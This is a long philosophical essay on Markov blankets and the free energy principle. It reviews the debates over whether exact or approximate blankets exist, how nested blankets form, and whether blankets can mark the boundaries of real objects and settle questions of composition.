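Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, replied from Friston's side. They agree that an absence of direct influence does not generally produce a blanket, and they work out when it does. They assume that Q, the part of the flow that circulates among equally probable states, does not link the internal and active states to the external and sensory ones. A blanket then exists exactly when Q_ψs × H_sλ = 0, where Q_ψs is the circulation between external and sensory states and H_sλ is the precision entry that joins sensory and internal states. With one variable of each kind, this requires one of the two factors to be zero. With many variables, each entry of the product is a sum over the sensory states, so it is zero if no sensory state is linked both to external states through Q and to internal states through H.

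Heins and Da Costa argue that exact Markov blankets become likely in large systems if most variables interact with only a few others. For example, if two lists of ten numbers each have three non-zero entries in random positions, the chance that none of these entries fall in the same position is 29%. If the lists have 1,000 numbers and still only three non-zero entries each, the chance is 99.1%.

That percentage applies to a single pair of inside and outside variables, and a blanket has to work for every pair. With 100 internal and 1,000 external variables, there are 100,000 pairs, and at 0.9% each, about 900 would still fail the condition. Heins and Da Costa may have a better case if the links follow the layout of a body instead of falling at random. In a thick membrane, the sensory states that circulate with the outside could lie on the outer face and those associated with the inside on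 the inner face, so that none does both. But the argument also assumes that H is sparse, and since each zero in H is itself a conditional independence, this comes close to assuming what the critics doubt. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that how rare blankets are depends on which systems one expects to meet, and they leave checking whether realistic models satisfy the conditions to future work.

*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), which Friston co-wrote, makes the stronger claim that "essentially all physical systems feature Markov blankets". It treats the result of Aguilera and colleagues as a fact about very small linear systems. That is not quite fair, because their formula also holds when each group contains many variables. The defence depends instead on what happens when systems become both large and sparse.

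In *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (2022), Sakthivadivel offers a proof of one of Friston's conjectures about such systems. However, the coupling he shows to be ubiquitous is "controlled, but not strictly sparse". *One person's modus ponens* (2022) also relies on a weaker kind of blanket to answer a different critique. Raja and colleagues had argued that the free energy principle does not cover some interesting systems, because it applies only to systems with blankets and these have none. The reply accepts the logic but rejects the premise that some interesting systems have no blankets, on the ground that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as systems gain dimensions. These blankets are "soft", meaning that they do not completely seal off the inside. A blanket index measures how far a system is from a perfect blanket, on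 a scale that runs from zero for a strict blanket towards dense coupling.

The critics and defenders therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, since exact blankets may be rare while approximate ones are common. Beck and Ramstead attribute many of the objections to the older assumption that a blanket always has the same members, but a moving blanket still has to screen off the inside from the outside. Their algorithm builds this screening into the equations it fits, so a good fit shows that a model with a blanket describes the data well, but cannot show that the inside and outside are exactly independent given the blanket.

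### Blankets at an instant and blankets over a history

So far the blanket has been a set of present values. A commentary published with the article by Bruineberg and colleagues calls this a time-synchronous blanket, as opposed to a time-unrolled one, which consists of a whole history. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022), a study of two standard models from physics, tests only steady-state blankets and mentions blankets over time and over paths as alternatives.

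In the coin example, the blanket's present value does not screen off the inside from the outside, but its record does. Once we know the previous toss, we know both the inside and the outside, so observing one adds no information about the other.

The same reasoning works for any system with Friston's wiring, however strong or irregular the influences are. Divide time into short steps, and let a prime mark a variable's value at the next step. If the noise on the two sides is independent, the probability of a complete history is:

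P(start) × ∏ P(ψ′, s′ | ψ, s, a) × ∏ P(λ′, a′ | λ, s, a)

The sign ∏ denotes a product over all the steps. For a fixed record of sensory and active states, the first product varies only with the external history and the second only with the internal one. So if inside and outside were independent given the blanket at the start, they are independent given the full record. This independence is exact and does not require symmetry or large numbers.

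A blanket over a history also suits living things better, because an exact blanket at one instant rules out useful memory. Biehl and colleagues note that with such an instantaneous blanket, the inside can't predict the outside any better than the present blanket does. A squirrel that looks away from a buried nut but remembers where it is would be a counterexample, because its brain carries information about the nut that its eyes and muscles currently don't. Given everything the squirrel has ever seen and done, however, its brain may add no information about the nut.

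Apart from the condition at the start, the proof of the exact zero uses only the wiring and the independence of the noise. Any variables we choose as the inside will therefore pass, as long as the blanket contains their parents, their children and their children's other parents. A history-based test can confirm that a membrane screens off a cell, but it also confirms that a thin layer of air screens off an arbitrary cube of air.

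### Three standards for having a blanket

A theorist who wants Markov blankets to mark the boundaries of real things has to decide what counts as having one. Each of the three main options fails at a different point.

The most generous standard counts the neighbours of any set of variables in the wiring, meaning its parents, children and co-parents, as its Markov blanket. Friston's simulated soup of 128 particles contains about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different groups of particles, and each has a blanket unless its neighbours include every other particle. A trout-turkey, made of half a trout and half a turkey, also has one in the water and air around its two halves. This standard is exact, but it gives almost every collection a boundary, as a universalist would, so it cannot restrict composition or choose among overlapping candidates.

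Whether a physical system has an exact Markov blanket depends on the physics. In Newton's theory of gravity, every body directly influences every other, so a planet's blanket would include the rest of the universe. A modeller who wants a smaller blanket must disregard influences below some strength, which makes the blanket only approximate. One reply is that influences travel at a finite speed, so over a short enough time only nearby matter and fields count. But every region of space would then have an exact blanket, whether or not it is a unified system.

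By contrast, if we require exact independence at each instant, almost nothing has a boundary, including cells and squirrels. In the family of systems that Biehl and colleagues describe, if we fix one of the coupling strengths, the crucial entry is zero only at a few separate values of the other. A system with couplings drawn from a continuous range would have no chance of having one of those values unless something such as perfect symmetry forced it to. The few things that do have a boundary would lose it at the slightest change in a coupling, which is the kind of abrupt cut-off that Sider argues is incredible. Nor could anyone confirm by measurement that a system has such a boundary, since no finite set of observations can rule out arbitrarily small nonzero partial correlations.

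Allowing some leakage across the blanket gives the most sensible verdicts, since a cell leaks a little and a cloud leaks a great deal. But leakage comes in degrees, so we can line up systems whose partial correlations between inside and outside rise from 0 to 0.15 in steps as fine as we like. Any limit on leakage therefore has the same problem as "close enough" did for parts, because "small" leaves borderline cases and a cutoff such as 0.05 is arbitrary.

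### Whether there is a principled tolerance

If a leak counts as negligible whenever nobody could detect it, as a defender might say, then the boundary depends on the size of the data set. The leak in the altered Gaussian example would go undetected with 300 observations and probably be detected with 30,000, although the system is the same in both cases.

It is also unclear which leak to measure. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) simulates chemical spots that grow and divide, and tests whether the net flow of the two chemicals across a spot's edge acts as a blanket. It measures independence with both partial correlation and conditional mutual information, because correlation can miss nonlinear dependence. Its estimation method works badly with many variables, so the study replaces the full interior and exterior with a few summary quantities.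 Each of these choices affects the answer. Summaries of the two sides can hide a leak between details they omit, while a summary of the blanket can create an apparent leak that the full boundary would have screened off.

Another difficulty is that small leaks add up in large systems. A thousand independent copies of the altered Gaussian example, taken together as one system, leak 1.25 nats at every observation, more than the information in a coin toss. Under a limit on total leakage, the large system would have no blanket even though each of its parts would. A limit per variable would avoid this, but a large system could then leak a lot of information and still qualify.

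A more promising idea is to derive the limit from what the boundary does. One could call a leak negligible if it makes no difference to whether a living thing survives. This gives a reason for the limit and allows it to differ between a bacterium and a whale, but it supplies no limit for a stone or a flame. It also assumes we already know which thing's survival is at stake, and the blanket was supposed to determine that. And because a leak of any size might slightly change the odds of survival, we would still have to say how large a change counts.

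Physicists often accept concepts that are exact only in a limit. In standard theory, the boundary between water and ice is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large sample, yet physicists still treat ice as real. A defender of Markov blankets could likewise treat them as exact in infinitely large sparse systems and nearly exact in real ones. This is a good reason to use blankets in models, but it does not establish how large or how sparse a finite system must be before it has a boundary.

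The remaining option is to drop the tolerance, compare candidate boundaries, and take the one that leaks least. Barring ties, the answer is exact. Beck and Ramstead make a comparison of this general kind when they prefer the simplest accurate description. But some boundary will leak least even in a jar of gas, so the method tells us where a thing's edge is only if we already believe that there is a thing. We could instead require that a boundary leak less than any other we could make by adding or removing one variable. But in a real gas, chance fluctuations would produce countless boundaries that meet this requirement by a tiny margin. To exclude those, we would have to set a minimum margin.

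How serious this is depends on what the blanket is used for. Sider's argument rules out borderline cases of existence but not of classification. Universalists already accept that the molecules of a cloud compose something, so they can use a tolerance to classify the cloud as poorly unified, and it doesn't matter if some clouds are borderline. A defender of restricted composition who uses the same tolerance to decide whether the cloud exists must either accept that existence can be vague or defend the exact value of the tolerance.

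## Blankets within blankets, and whether one of them is privileged

A human body has a Markov blanket, and so does each of its organs and cells. Even if theorists agreed on how much leakage to tolerate, they would still have to say which of these blankets, if any, marks the boundary of the real system. Some theorists also extend the series beyond the body. *An Active Inference Account of Touch and Verbal Communication in Therapy* includes organisations and nations, because every country maintains a boundary between its inside and its outside. But a border does not make events in a country conditionally independent of events abroad, because citizens phone foreigners and read foreign newspapers. If everyone with foreign contacts belongs to the blanket, the blanket may contain most of the population.

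Nested blankets raise one problem about levels, such as the cell, the organ and the body, and another about edges at a single level, such as whether a diving insect's blanket includes the air it carries. Someone who believes in restricted composition can accept that a heart cell, a heart and a person are all wholes, although integrated information theory allows only one of several overlapping candidates to be a conscious system. At a single level, however, only one of the candidate edges can be right, since nobody wants to count two insects that differ only by a bubble.

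### From cells to organs

The method for building a higher-level blanket has four steps:

1. Work out which states influence which, and group them into things that each have internal states and a blanket.
2. Discard the internal states. They affect other things only through the blanket, so they make no further difference to how things interact.
3. Average the blanket states of each thing, keep the averages that change slowly, and treat the fast remainder as noise.
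4. Treat the averages as the states of a new, coarser system, and start again.

*Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* takes this approach from renormalisation, which physicists use to describe one system at successively coarser scales. It groups states using the Jacobian, a matrix of how each state's rate of change depends on every other state. Larger things also tend to change more slowly. Ramstead, Badcock and Friston (2018), in *Answering Schrödinger's question*, point out that changes that serve a purpose at one level count as fast random fluctuations at the level above. For example, an ion channel in a heart cell opens and closes within milliseconds, so a description of the heartbeat can treat any one opening as noise.

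A small calculation shows how the averaging affects a blanket. Suppose three cells sit in a row. Two variables describe the middle cell, one for each patch of membrane facing a neighbour, and one variable describes each neighbour. Every variable tends to return to zero, is subject to the same amount of noise, and has a symmetric influence on the variables next to it. Suppose also that the precision matrix has 2 on the diagonal, −1 for each adjacent pair and 0 everywhere else. The entry for the two neighbours is 0, so the two patches together form an exact blanket between them.

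The average of the patches is the natural choice for the middle cell's state at the next level because, if the neighbours stay at zero, a disturbance to the average takes three times as long to die away as a disturbance to the difference between the patches. But the average does not screen the neighbours off from each other. Given the average alone, their partial correlation is −1/11, or about −0.09. If the left neighbour is high, the left patch is probably high too. Since the average is fixed, the right patch must then be low, so the right neighbour is probably low.

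Keeping both patches would restore the exact blanket but undo the averaging. In a larger system, a theorist could reduce the leak by keeping several slow quantities for each cell, but would have to decide how many to keep. Exact blankets at one level therefore do not guarantee an exact blanket at the next, and the theorist must decide at every step how much leak to tolerate.

Anyone can average the states of any collection, including the hearts of two strangers. Kirchhoff and colleagues add a condition that would exclude such cases. They hold that we can speak meaningfully of a blanket around a group only if the parts' collective behaviour feeds back on them, so that the whole keeps its own free energy low. They compare this to the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture that changes colour in regular waves. The molecules produce an overall, slowly changing pattern of concentrations,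 which controls how they react.

This feedback condition is a better guide to unity than the blanket. Two strangers have an average heart rate, for example, but that average has no effect on either heart. However, feedback comes in degrees. A crowd leaving a stadium constrains each person slightly, a marching band constrains its members more, and a body constrains its cells a great deal. Kirchhoff and colleagues do not say how much feedback a group needs to meet the condition.

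### Whether the levels form by themselves

Kirchhoff and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown that nested blankets emerge from the interactions of smaller things. Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) took up that task with computer simulations in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*. They start with subsystems, called cells by analogy, that have their own blankets, and run the system until it settles into a stable configuration. They then extend the simulation to configurations made up of configurations.

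The hypothesis is that a group of cells will organise itself if each cell "believes" that it belongs to a group with a blanket. This belief is a feature of the cell's behaviour. The cell's internal dynamics embody a generative model, a probabilistic model of how outside states affect its blanket. Palacios and colleagues specify the beliefs in terms of signalling, or how each cell influences the others and is influenced by them. They report that cells with suitable models form a blanket around the whole group, as the cells of an organ might, and conclude that minimising free energy is enough to explain the hierarchy of blankets.

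They also say that this does not happen in every system of interacting parts. It requires "the right sort of generative model", which they suggest evolution provides. This limits what we can learn about composition from the simulation. If every guest at a dinner has a card naming the people to sit beside, a seating plan will emerge without a host, but its shape comes from the cards. Similarly, the simulation is good evidence that local rules can produce a higher-level boundary, but it does not give us a way to test whether the members of an unfamiliar collection form a whole unless we already know how to recognise the right sort of model.

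### Which blanket bounds the agent

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy gives the mind a definite boundary. *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (Clark 2017) quotes him as placing the start of the mind at the receptors that register the outside world, the position of the body and the body's internal condition, and its end where the brain delivers its predictions about bodily position, mainly in the spinal cord. Hohwy's reason is that once we know the states of these inputs and outputs, along with the system's prior expectations, information about anything farther out doesn't help us predict what the system will do. On this view, most of the body is outside the mind.

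Hohwy also uses blankets to define agents. For him, an agent is a system that persists by keeping its free energy low, and its continued existence is evidence for the model of the world it embodies. Clark reads this as drawing the boundary around the whole organism. If so, a person's stomach is outside the mind but inside the agent, and the two uses of blankets give different boundaries.

Hohwy selects the blanket at the sensory receptors as the boundary of the mind and rejects the others. The definition of a blanket does not explain this choice. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe a blanket at each level of the brain's hierarchy, where descending predictions serve as active states and ascending prediction errors serve as sensory states. Once we know the states of any of these blankets, the states beyond it give no further information about the states inside. Hohwy therefore needs a further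 reason to draw the boundary at the receptors rather than somewhere inside the cortex.

One could rank the candidates by how well each keeps its long-run free energy low, which amounts to ranking them by the entropy of their blanket states when their beliefs are accurate. But for variables with a finite number of values, adding a variable can never reduce the total entropy, so a single receptor would always do at least as well as the whole set of sense organs. Dividing by the number of variables avoids that problem but ranks a stone in a drawer first, because its surface hardly changes. For continuous variables, the ranking also depends on units, since measuring a length in millimetres instead of metres adds about 6.9 nats to its entropy.

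Clark rejects the search for a single boundary. He argues that blankets support his view that thinking depends on the body and on action, and sometimes extends into the surroundings. An organism has several blankets at once, and they change over time. He accepts that finding a blanket shows some kind of boundary exists, but says theorists choose which boundaries to stress based on what they want to explain. He therefore keeps the individual boundaries but gives up on a rule for choosing among them.

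Clark's main example of a changing boundary is the caterpillar. Inside the chrysalis, most of its body breaks down into undifferentiated cells, from which a butterfly forms. Clark identifies the agent with the whole life cycle, since the breakdown is part of how the animal keeps itself going. Kirchhoff and colleagues find this convincing. But if the caterpillar and butterfly have different blankets, something other than a blanket must make them stages of one agent. It is also unclear why the cycle should end with the butterfly, which lays eggs that produce more caterpillars. The stages together might equally well make up a lineage that lasts for thousands of years.

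Ramstead and colleagues also decline to single out one level. They compare moving between levels to zooming in and out of a photograph. They say that moving up a level changes our level of description, the way we measure the system, or our perspective on its organisation, but not the system itself. The right level therefore depends on the question. A cardiologist and an epidemiologist, for example, can study the same patients at different levels without either being wrong.

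This is sensible advice for scientists but awkward for anyone who hopes that a new blanket at a higher level marks a new object. If the heart is only a coarser description of its cells, a nihilist can accept the description and deny that there is a heart. Ramstead and colleagues do restrict where organisation can occur, since they expect larger structures to be slower. But this rules out few candidates, because a cloud is also larger and slower than its droplets.

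Kirchhoff and colleagues, among them Julian Kiverstein, offer something closer to a rule for where the edges lie. The water boatman is an insect that breathes underwater by trapping air bubbles with tiny hairs on its abdomen. As the insect uses up the oxygen, more flows in from the water, so the bubbles can last a long time. Kirchhoff and colleagues include the bubbles in the insect's blanket because without them it could not keep its free energy low, so an organism's boundary need not coincide with its skin.

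But the water boatman also could not survive without the pond, or the sun that warms it. If everything an organism needs is part of it, its boundary will include much of its environment. The bubbles are a plausible case because the insect collects and holds on to them, which it does not do with the pond. So the test needs to cover what the organism does as well as what it needs.

### Composition as compression

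In 2023, the philosopher Alexander Bird proposed a criterion for composition based on compressing information, without mentioning blankets. When things are fastened together, their positions and movements are correlated, so each carries information about the others. For example, it takes 3,000 coordinates to give the positions of 1,000 particles, but if the particles form a rigid stone of known shape, six numbers are enough, three for its location and three for its orientation. Bird proposes that things compose an object when they form a maximal, indivisible collection and the relevant information about the object compresses the corresponding information about them. The compression has to be efficient but may lose some detail.

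*Constraining the Compression* (Beni 2024) raises several objections to this. A map compresses information about the regions it shows, but the regions do not compose the map. Bird could require that the parts and the whole move together, but a model train carried inside a real train moves with the real train and is not composed of it. Beni also describes a fleet of ships whose crews all steer by the Little Dipper. The stars give the crews compressed information about the fleet's course, but the ships and stars do not compose a single object, a "shipstar". Bird might answer that ships and stars are not a maximal, indivisible collection, but Beni objects that Bird gives no precise account of that phrase.

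Bird has a partial reply to the last example. A ship's turn does not affect the stars, so they hold no up-to-date information about the ships. The fleet without the stars is a harder case for him. If ten ships always share a heading, one number gives all ten headings, yet the convoy is not obviously a further object. Bird's criterion needs a measure of which collection is maximal, and integrated information theory at least defines the quantity it maximises.

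Beni also doubts Bird's claim that compression is objective, in the sense that it does not depend on anyone's perspective or interests. Bird borrows the idea that objects are patterns from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who allowed that two theories might disagree about what is pattern and what is noise. Bird also restricts the criterion to "relevant" information, meaning information that helps explain things, and conjectures that compression will pick out the same objects as good scientific explanations. Beni replies that philosophers disagree about what makes an explanation simple or unifying. If they did agree, he adds, we could use simplicity and unification to identify objects and would not need compression.

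Bird's proposal allows some loss of detail, which makes this problem worse, because whether a shorter description is good enough depends on how much error we accept. A single position is a good summary of a swarm of bees for a farmer who wants to avoid it, but a poor one for a biologist counting visits to flowers. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm settles the same trade-off with a standard formula, but the answer still depends on the measurements and the family of models that the user supplies.

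### Composition as a shared reduction of entropy

Beni accepts Bird's aim of restricting composition but thinks that compression alone is too general. He mentions two physical alternatives. Kerry McKenzie and F. A. Muller require that the parts form a bound state, meaning that their total energy is negative and separating them would take energy. Michael te Vrugt appeals to conditions such as thermal contact. The bound-state rule is exact because it has a natural cut-off at zero energy. But if gravity counts, the Earth is bound to every stone and animal on it, so the rule will more readily count a planet-sized whole as an object than a dog.

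Beni looks instead to the physics of living things. John Collier, James Ladyman and Don Ross had suggested that different measures of information could pick out different kinds of objects. One is thermodynamic depth, the minimum entropy generated as a state evolves, which they thought suitable for biological objects. Beni connects this to the free energy principle, according to which organisms limit their entropy, and he says they do this at many scales, from the single cell upwards. He proposes that parts compose a genuine whole when they work together to reduce their collective entropy and so maintain the system's structure and functioning.

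Beni restricts this criterion to self-organising entities, and notes that this brings him close to van Inwagen's restriction of composition to living things. He thinks that Bird's criterion applies to everything but is less objective than his own, which covers less. He thinks his criterion isn't arbitrary, because reducing entropy keeps an organism alive.

Beni gives no formula for collective entropy, and the obvious ones don't fit his purpose. Minimising joint entropy, for example, would favour parts that do nothing over parts that cooperate. Suppose a system has two parts, each either on or off. If each is on half the time, their joint entropy is 1.39 nats when they are independent and 0.69 nats when they always match. If both are permanently off, it is zero.

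We could measure only the reduction due to coordination by subtracting the joint entropy from the sum of the separate entropies. The matching parts would then score 0.69 nats, while the independent parts and the inactive ones would both score zero. But two barometers in the same town would also score well, because they respond to the same weather. And adding another part never lowers the score, so no system could score higher than the whole universe. Beni's requirement that the parts help to maintain the system rules out the barometers, but it relies on a causal role that the entropies do not measure.

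The restriction to self-organising things also needs support from outside the free energy principle. Kirchhoff and colleagues discuss two pendulum clocks that hang from a movable beam and fall into step. The beam acts as a blanket between them, and each clock carries information about the other, so under the theory each is inferring the other's state. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this "mere active inference". They argue that a living thing has a model of the future that lets it choose among possible actions, as when an animal that cannot swim keeps away from a riverbank. They call this "adaptive active inference".

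This distinction would keep pendulums out of Beni's domain, but it might also exclude some living things. Clark describes a single-celled organism that simply reacts to chemical gradients, and says that calling it a predictor is either false or shorthand for saying that its structure suits its environment. Such a cell doesn't qualify if adaptive inference requires real prediction of the results of future actions. It does qualify if a structure that evolution has suited to future conditions is enough, but then natural selection is what separates the cell from the pendulum.

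Beni accepts that his criterion gives no sharp borders, because self-organising things constantly interact with their environment. His example is *Armillaria ostoyae*, a fungus that spreads underground and has no clear edge. He claims only as much objectivity as our best science can provide from within what Dennett called the intentional stance, the practice of explaining a system by treating it as having beliefs and aims. He says his view is even compatible with a limited anti-realism about the parts of scientific theories that mention composition.

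The fuzzy edge of a fungus is not a serious problem, because something can definitely exist even when it is vague which atoms belong to it, as Merricks's example of the atom drifting away from Alice shows. Beni's difficulty is with cases where it is unclear whether there is a whole at all. When food runs out, the single-celled amoebae of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* gather by the thousand into a slug that crawls as a unit. They change gradually from each maintaining itself to together maintaining a single body. If the slug is an object and the scattered amoebae are not, Sider's argument applies to the slime mould just as it does to the half-made hammer.

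### Boundaries that organisms keep rebuilding

The same organism illustrates a more basic objection. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (Nave, 2022) argues that living things differ from machines because they continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries and other components. A moving *Dictyostelium* cell replaces its whole membrane in roughly four to ten minutes by taking in pieces of it and adding new ones. The membrane loses its molecules as Friston's candle flame does, only more slowly. If the blanket consists of particular molecules, the blanket that supposedly makes a cell what it is disappears long before the cell dies.

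A defender can say that the blanket consists of roles, such as receptor or channel, which different molecules fill at different times. Nave replies that we must then identify the cell's organisation before we can test for conditional independence, and that it is unclear what the blanket adds after that. Beck and Ramstead's moving blankets partly meet this objection, because their algorithm finds the membership at each moment together with the blanket. But Beck and Ramstead still need rules about what counts as the same object over time, which they write into the equations that the algorithm fits.

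Nave's deeper point is that a network of conditional independencies describes how a boundary constrains what happens on each side of it, but leaves out how those events can produce the boundary. The beam that couples the two pendulum clocks stays in place when they run down, and will couple them again if someone sets them going. A cell's membrane, by contrast, soon falls apart when metabolism stops, because the metabolism was producing it.

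This is right about the blanket test, but less so about the wider theory. Palacios and colleagues describe life as having evolved ways to generate, maintain and repair blankets, and Friston's simulated soup fell apart when he disabled some of its particles. But the definition of a blanket doesn't require this upkeep. A sheet of glass between two rooms can satisfy it as well as a membrane can, even if nothing in either room repairs the glass.

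Repair might provide a rule for drawing the boundary. Kirchhoff and colleagues connect blankets to operational closure, an idea from theoretical biology about networks of processes that sustain one another. They quote Ezequiel Di Paolo's remark that a process does not belong to such a network if the network influences it but it conditions no process in the network. We can make this exact by drawing an arrow from each process to every process it helps to sustain. Two processes belong to the same system if we can follow arrows from the first to the second and back. Once we have drawn the arrows, this rule sorts all processes into separate groups with no borderline cases.

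The mutual-dependence rule does better than the test of what an organism needs. It excludes the sun, which sustains the water boatman but does not depend on it. It includes the bubbles, because the insect's hairs hold them in place and they keep the insect alive. The rule also settles which level counts as the system. A heart and the rest of the body depend on each other, so they form a single group, and the heart does not count as a separate system.

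The arrows of dependence extend beyond the bubbles. The water boatman breathes out carbon dioxide, which algae in the pond use to produce oxygen, and some of that oxygen flows back into the bubbles. The insect and the algae therefore help to sustain each other, so they belong to the same group. Leaving out the algae requires a threshold for how strong or direct a dependence must be to be drawn as an arrow, and moving that threshold changes the system from an insect to a pond.

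## Whether blankets belong to the world or to the model of it

Whether the water boatman forms one system with the algae depends on which dependencies someone draws as arrows. Markov blankets also depend on which variables someone lists, and Bruineberg and colleagues make this a central objection to treating blankets as the boundaries of real things. They argue that the term now covers two ideas. A *Pearl blanket* belongs to a model and is the set of variables a statistician needs to estimate another variable. A *Friston blanket* would be a boundary in the world, such as the edge of an organism, that exists whether or not anyone models it.

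"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" compares Pearl blankets with the contour lines on a map. The rivers and mountains on a map stand for things in the landscape, but the contour lines only help us read the map. The paper argues that many of Friston's followers have mistaken a feature of the model for a real boundary in the world.

In one of their examples, a 2018 paper, Micah Allen and Friston first write that a system's boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", which claims only that a model with a blanket fits the system. On the next page, they write that a system's existence depends on conserving "its boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket", which treats the blanket as something like a cell membrane. Other papers say that a blanket "induces" conditional independence between inside and outside. But a blanket in Pearl's sense is a set of variables given which inside and outside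 are independent, so it cannot cause the independence.

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two research projects that use Markov blankets. In "inference with a model", a scientist or an organism uses a model to estimate what it cannot observe, and any blankets are features of the model. In "inference within a model", theorists treat an organism and its surroundings as a network and look for the blanket that divides them. Only the second could show where a thing ends, but it needs a premise connecting the network to the world, which the mathematics of blankets does not provide.

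### Three ways to supply the premise

The boldest option is literalism, the view that the world is a network made of smaller networks. Bruineberg and colleagues call the result a "blanket-oriented ontology". They cite Richard Menary and Alexander Gillett, who argued in 2020 that it requires a strongly Platonist or Pythagorean attitude, on which reality is fundamentally mathematical. Matteo Colombo replies that literalists need not be embarrassed, since many mathematicians are Platonists and some theorists seriously argue that the universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple rules. This makes literalism respectable, but literalists still assume a theory of what the world is made of before they look for any blankets.

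Realists make the more modest claim that blankets in our models represent boundaries in the world, as a line on a map represents a coast. They therefore need a reason to trust one model's blankets over another's. The usual method is Bayesian model selection, which selects the model that best balances accuracy against complexity. But the model selected depends on the data and the question. For example, a brain scanner averages activity over small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, so no model fitted to its output will contain a blanket around a single neuron.

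Some realists say that only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy mark the boundaries of living or thinking things. This condition does not exclude much. Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg showed that a Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, can be analysed as minimising free energy. Few people think that a governor is alive or has a mind.

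Instrumentalists treat blankets as useful tools for building models and take no position on whether anything in the world corresponds to them. Bruineberg and colleagues find this view less problematic than the other two, but also less interesting. Colombo points out that even instrumentalists must show that blankets have been useful for something. He doubts that models based on the free energy principle have yet produced clear successes in prediction or control.

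### The knee-jerk reflex

Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a doctor who taps a patient's knee with a hammer. Their network has seven variables. The doctor's intention affects the hammer, and the patient's intention affects the motor command from her brain. The hammer and the motor command both affect neurons in her spine, which make her leg move. Someone else could also move the leg by kicking it.

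Suppose we choose the motor command as the inside. Its blanket contains the patient's intention (its parent), the spinal neurons (its child) and the doctor's hammer (its co-parent), so the boundary around an event in the patient's brain includes an object outside the patient's body. The hammer is included because, if we know that the spinal neurons fired, learning that the hammer struck makes it less likely that the brain sent a command.

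Choosing different variables as the inside does not solve this, and changing the list of variables changes the blanket again. The first two rows of the table are cases from the article, and the other rows apply the same definition.

| Variables in the model | Inside | Blanket |
|---|---|---|
| The original seven | motor command | patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer |
| The original seven | spinal neurons | motor command, hammer, leg movement, other person's kick |
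| The original seven | patient's intention, motor command, spinal neurons | hammer, leg movement, other person's kick |
| The hammer left out | motor command | patient's intention, spinal neurons, doctor's intention |
| Stretched muscle and sensory nerve added | motor command | patient's intention, spinal neurons, sensory nerve |

If the modeller leaves out the hammer, the doctor's intention affects the spinal neurons directly in the model and so joins the blanket. The last row addresses the objection that the original model is too crude. The hammer affects the spinal neurons only indirectly, by stretching a muscle, from which a nerve carries a signal to the spine. Once we add these steps, the nerve replaces the hammer in the blanket, and the boundary is much closer to where we would expect it to be.

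But there is no obvious place to stop adding steps. Bruineberg and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Anderson, who argued that we would end up with "the chemicals at the nearest synapse, or the ions at the last gate". They conclude that nobody can simply detect the relevant blanket and read off where the system ends.

But the example does not show that blankets are unreal. In the original network, once we know the patient's intention, the state of the spinal neurons and what the hammer did, we learn nothing more about the doctor's intention from the motor command. If the model is accurate, that is a fact about knees and doctors that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. The modeller's choices matter because a blanket has to screen off the inside from *all* the other variables on the list. When the sensory nerve is added, the old blanket fails, since the nerve's signal can still carry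 information about the command. Similarly, adding a town to a list can change which listed town is nearest to London without changing any distances.

So one can accept the knee-jerk example and still hold that every accurate model's blankets pick out real patterns. There are very many such patterns, and none of them is the single correct boundary. Friston agrees, writing with his co-authors in 2021 that "there is no pretense that there is any unique particular partition", and that choosing different internal states gives a different one.

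### Replies from the commentators

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries in 2022. Allen, who had co-written with Friston the passage in which the blanket becomes a physical boundary, sided with the critics. He complained of a "devil-may-care appropriation of computational concepts" in the field and listed some of his own papers as examples.

Mel Andrews thinks the critics are attacking a view nobody holds. Andrews treats modelling as a kind of pretence, harmless while everyone remembers that it is one, and reads the literature's loose talk about blankets as an invitation to imagine living things differently. This is a fair defence of much of what Friston's school has written. But it does not fit a 2019 paper by Ramstead, Kirchhoff and others, who write that their claims about cognitive systems' boundaries "are ontological" and that they are "letting the biological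 systems carve out their own boundaries". Andrews can defend the theory against the charge of confusion only by giving up such claims, which a rule for composition would need.

Ramstead replied that Pearl blankets and Friston blankets are both simply Markov blankets, so there are not two kinds to confuse. Jeff Beck argues for a similar conclusion. He says we only ever have models, so the warning not to mistake the map for the territory is true but irrelevant. He adds that if anything counts as the territory, it is our observations. In his view, Pearl blankets usually divide up a model's hidden variables, while Friston blankets divide up the observations. A blanket in the observations identifies an object, because we can ignore what is inside it and still predict what happens outside. For example, chemists can usually ignore the parts of a proton.

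Beck's account explains well why we treat protons as single things. But observations depend on instruments. A scanner that records blocks of tissue and a microelectrode that records single neurons give different territories, and a neuron is an object in only one of them. Someone who thinks the neuron was there before either instrument existed has to appeal to something behind the observations. Beck and Ramstead later used a rule of parsimony to choose among blankets, but this does not remove the dependence on instruments, because the rule compares models of whatever measurements the user supplies.

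Lincoln Colling notes that cognitive scientists have tried to draw boundaries from equations before. When two people sit side by side and swing their legs in opposite directions, their movements follow the same equations as the two wrists of one person. In both cases, the opposite rhythm breaks down at higher speeds and the limbs move in the same direction. Because the equations cannot be separated into one part for each limb, some theorists concluded that the two people form one system. Colling objects that physical details, not the equations, predict which things will synchronise. Two pendulum clocks can synchronise when they hang on the same wall, because the wall carries vibrations between them, but not when they hang on opposite walls. He asks believers in blankets for similar facts to justify placing a blanket at the skin rather than elsewhere.

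The leg-swingers are a good test for a theory of composition. If inseparable equations were enough to make a whole, a new object would appear when the leg-swingers find the rhythm and vanish when they stop. Hardly anyone would say that, just as hardly anyone would say that a new object appears when van Inwagen's two people lock hands.

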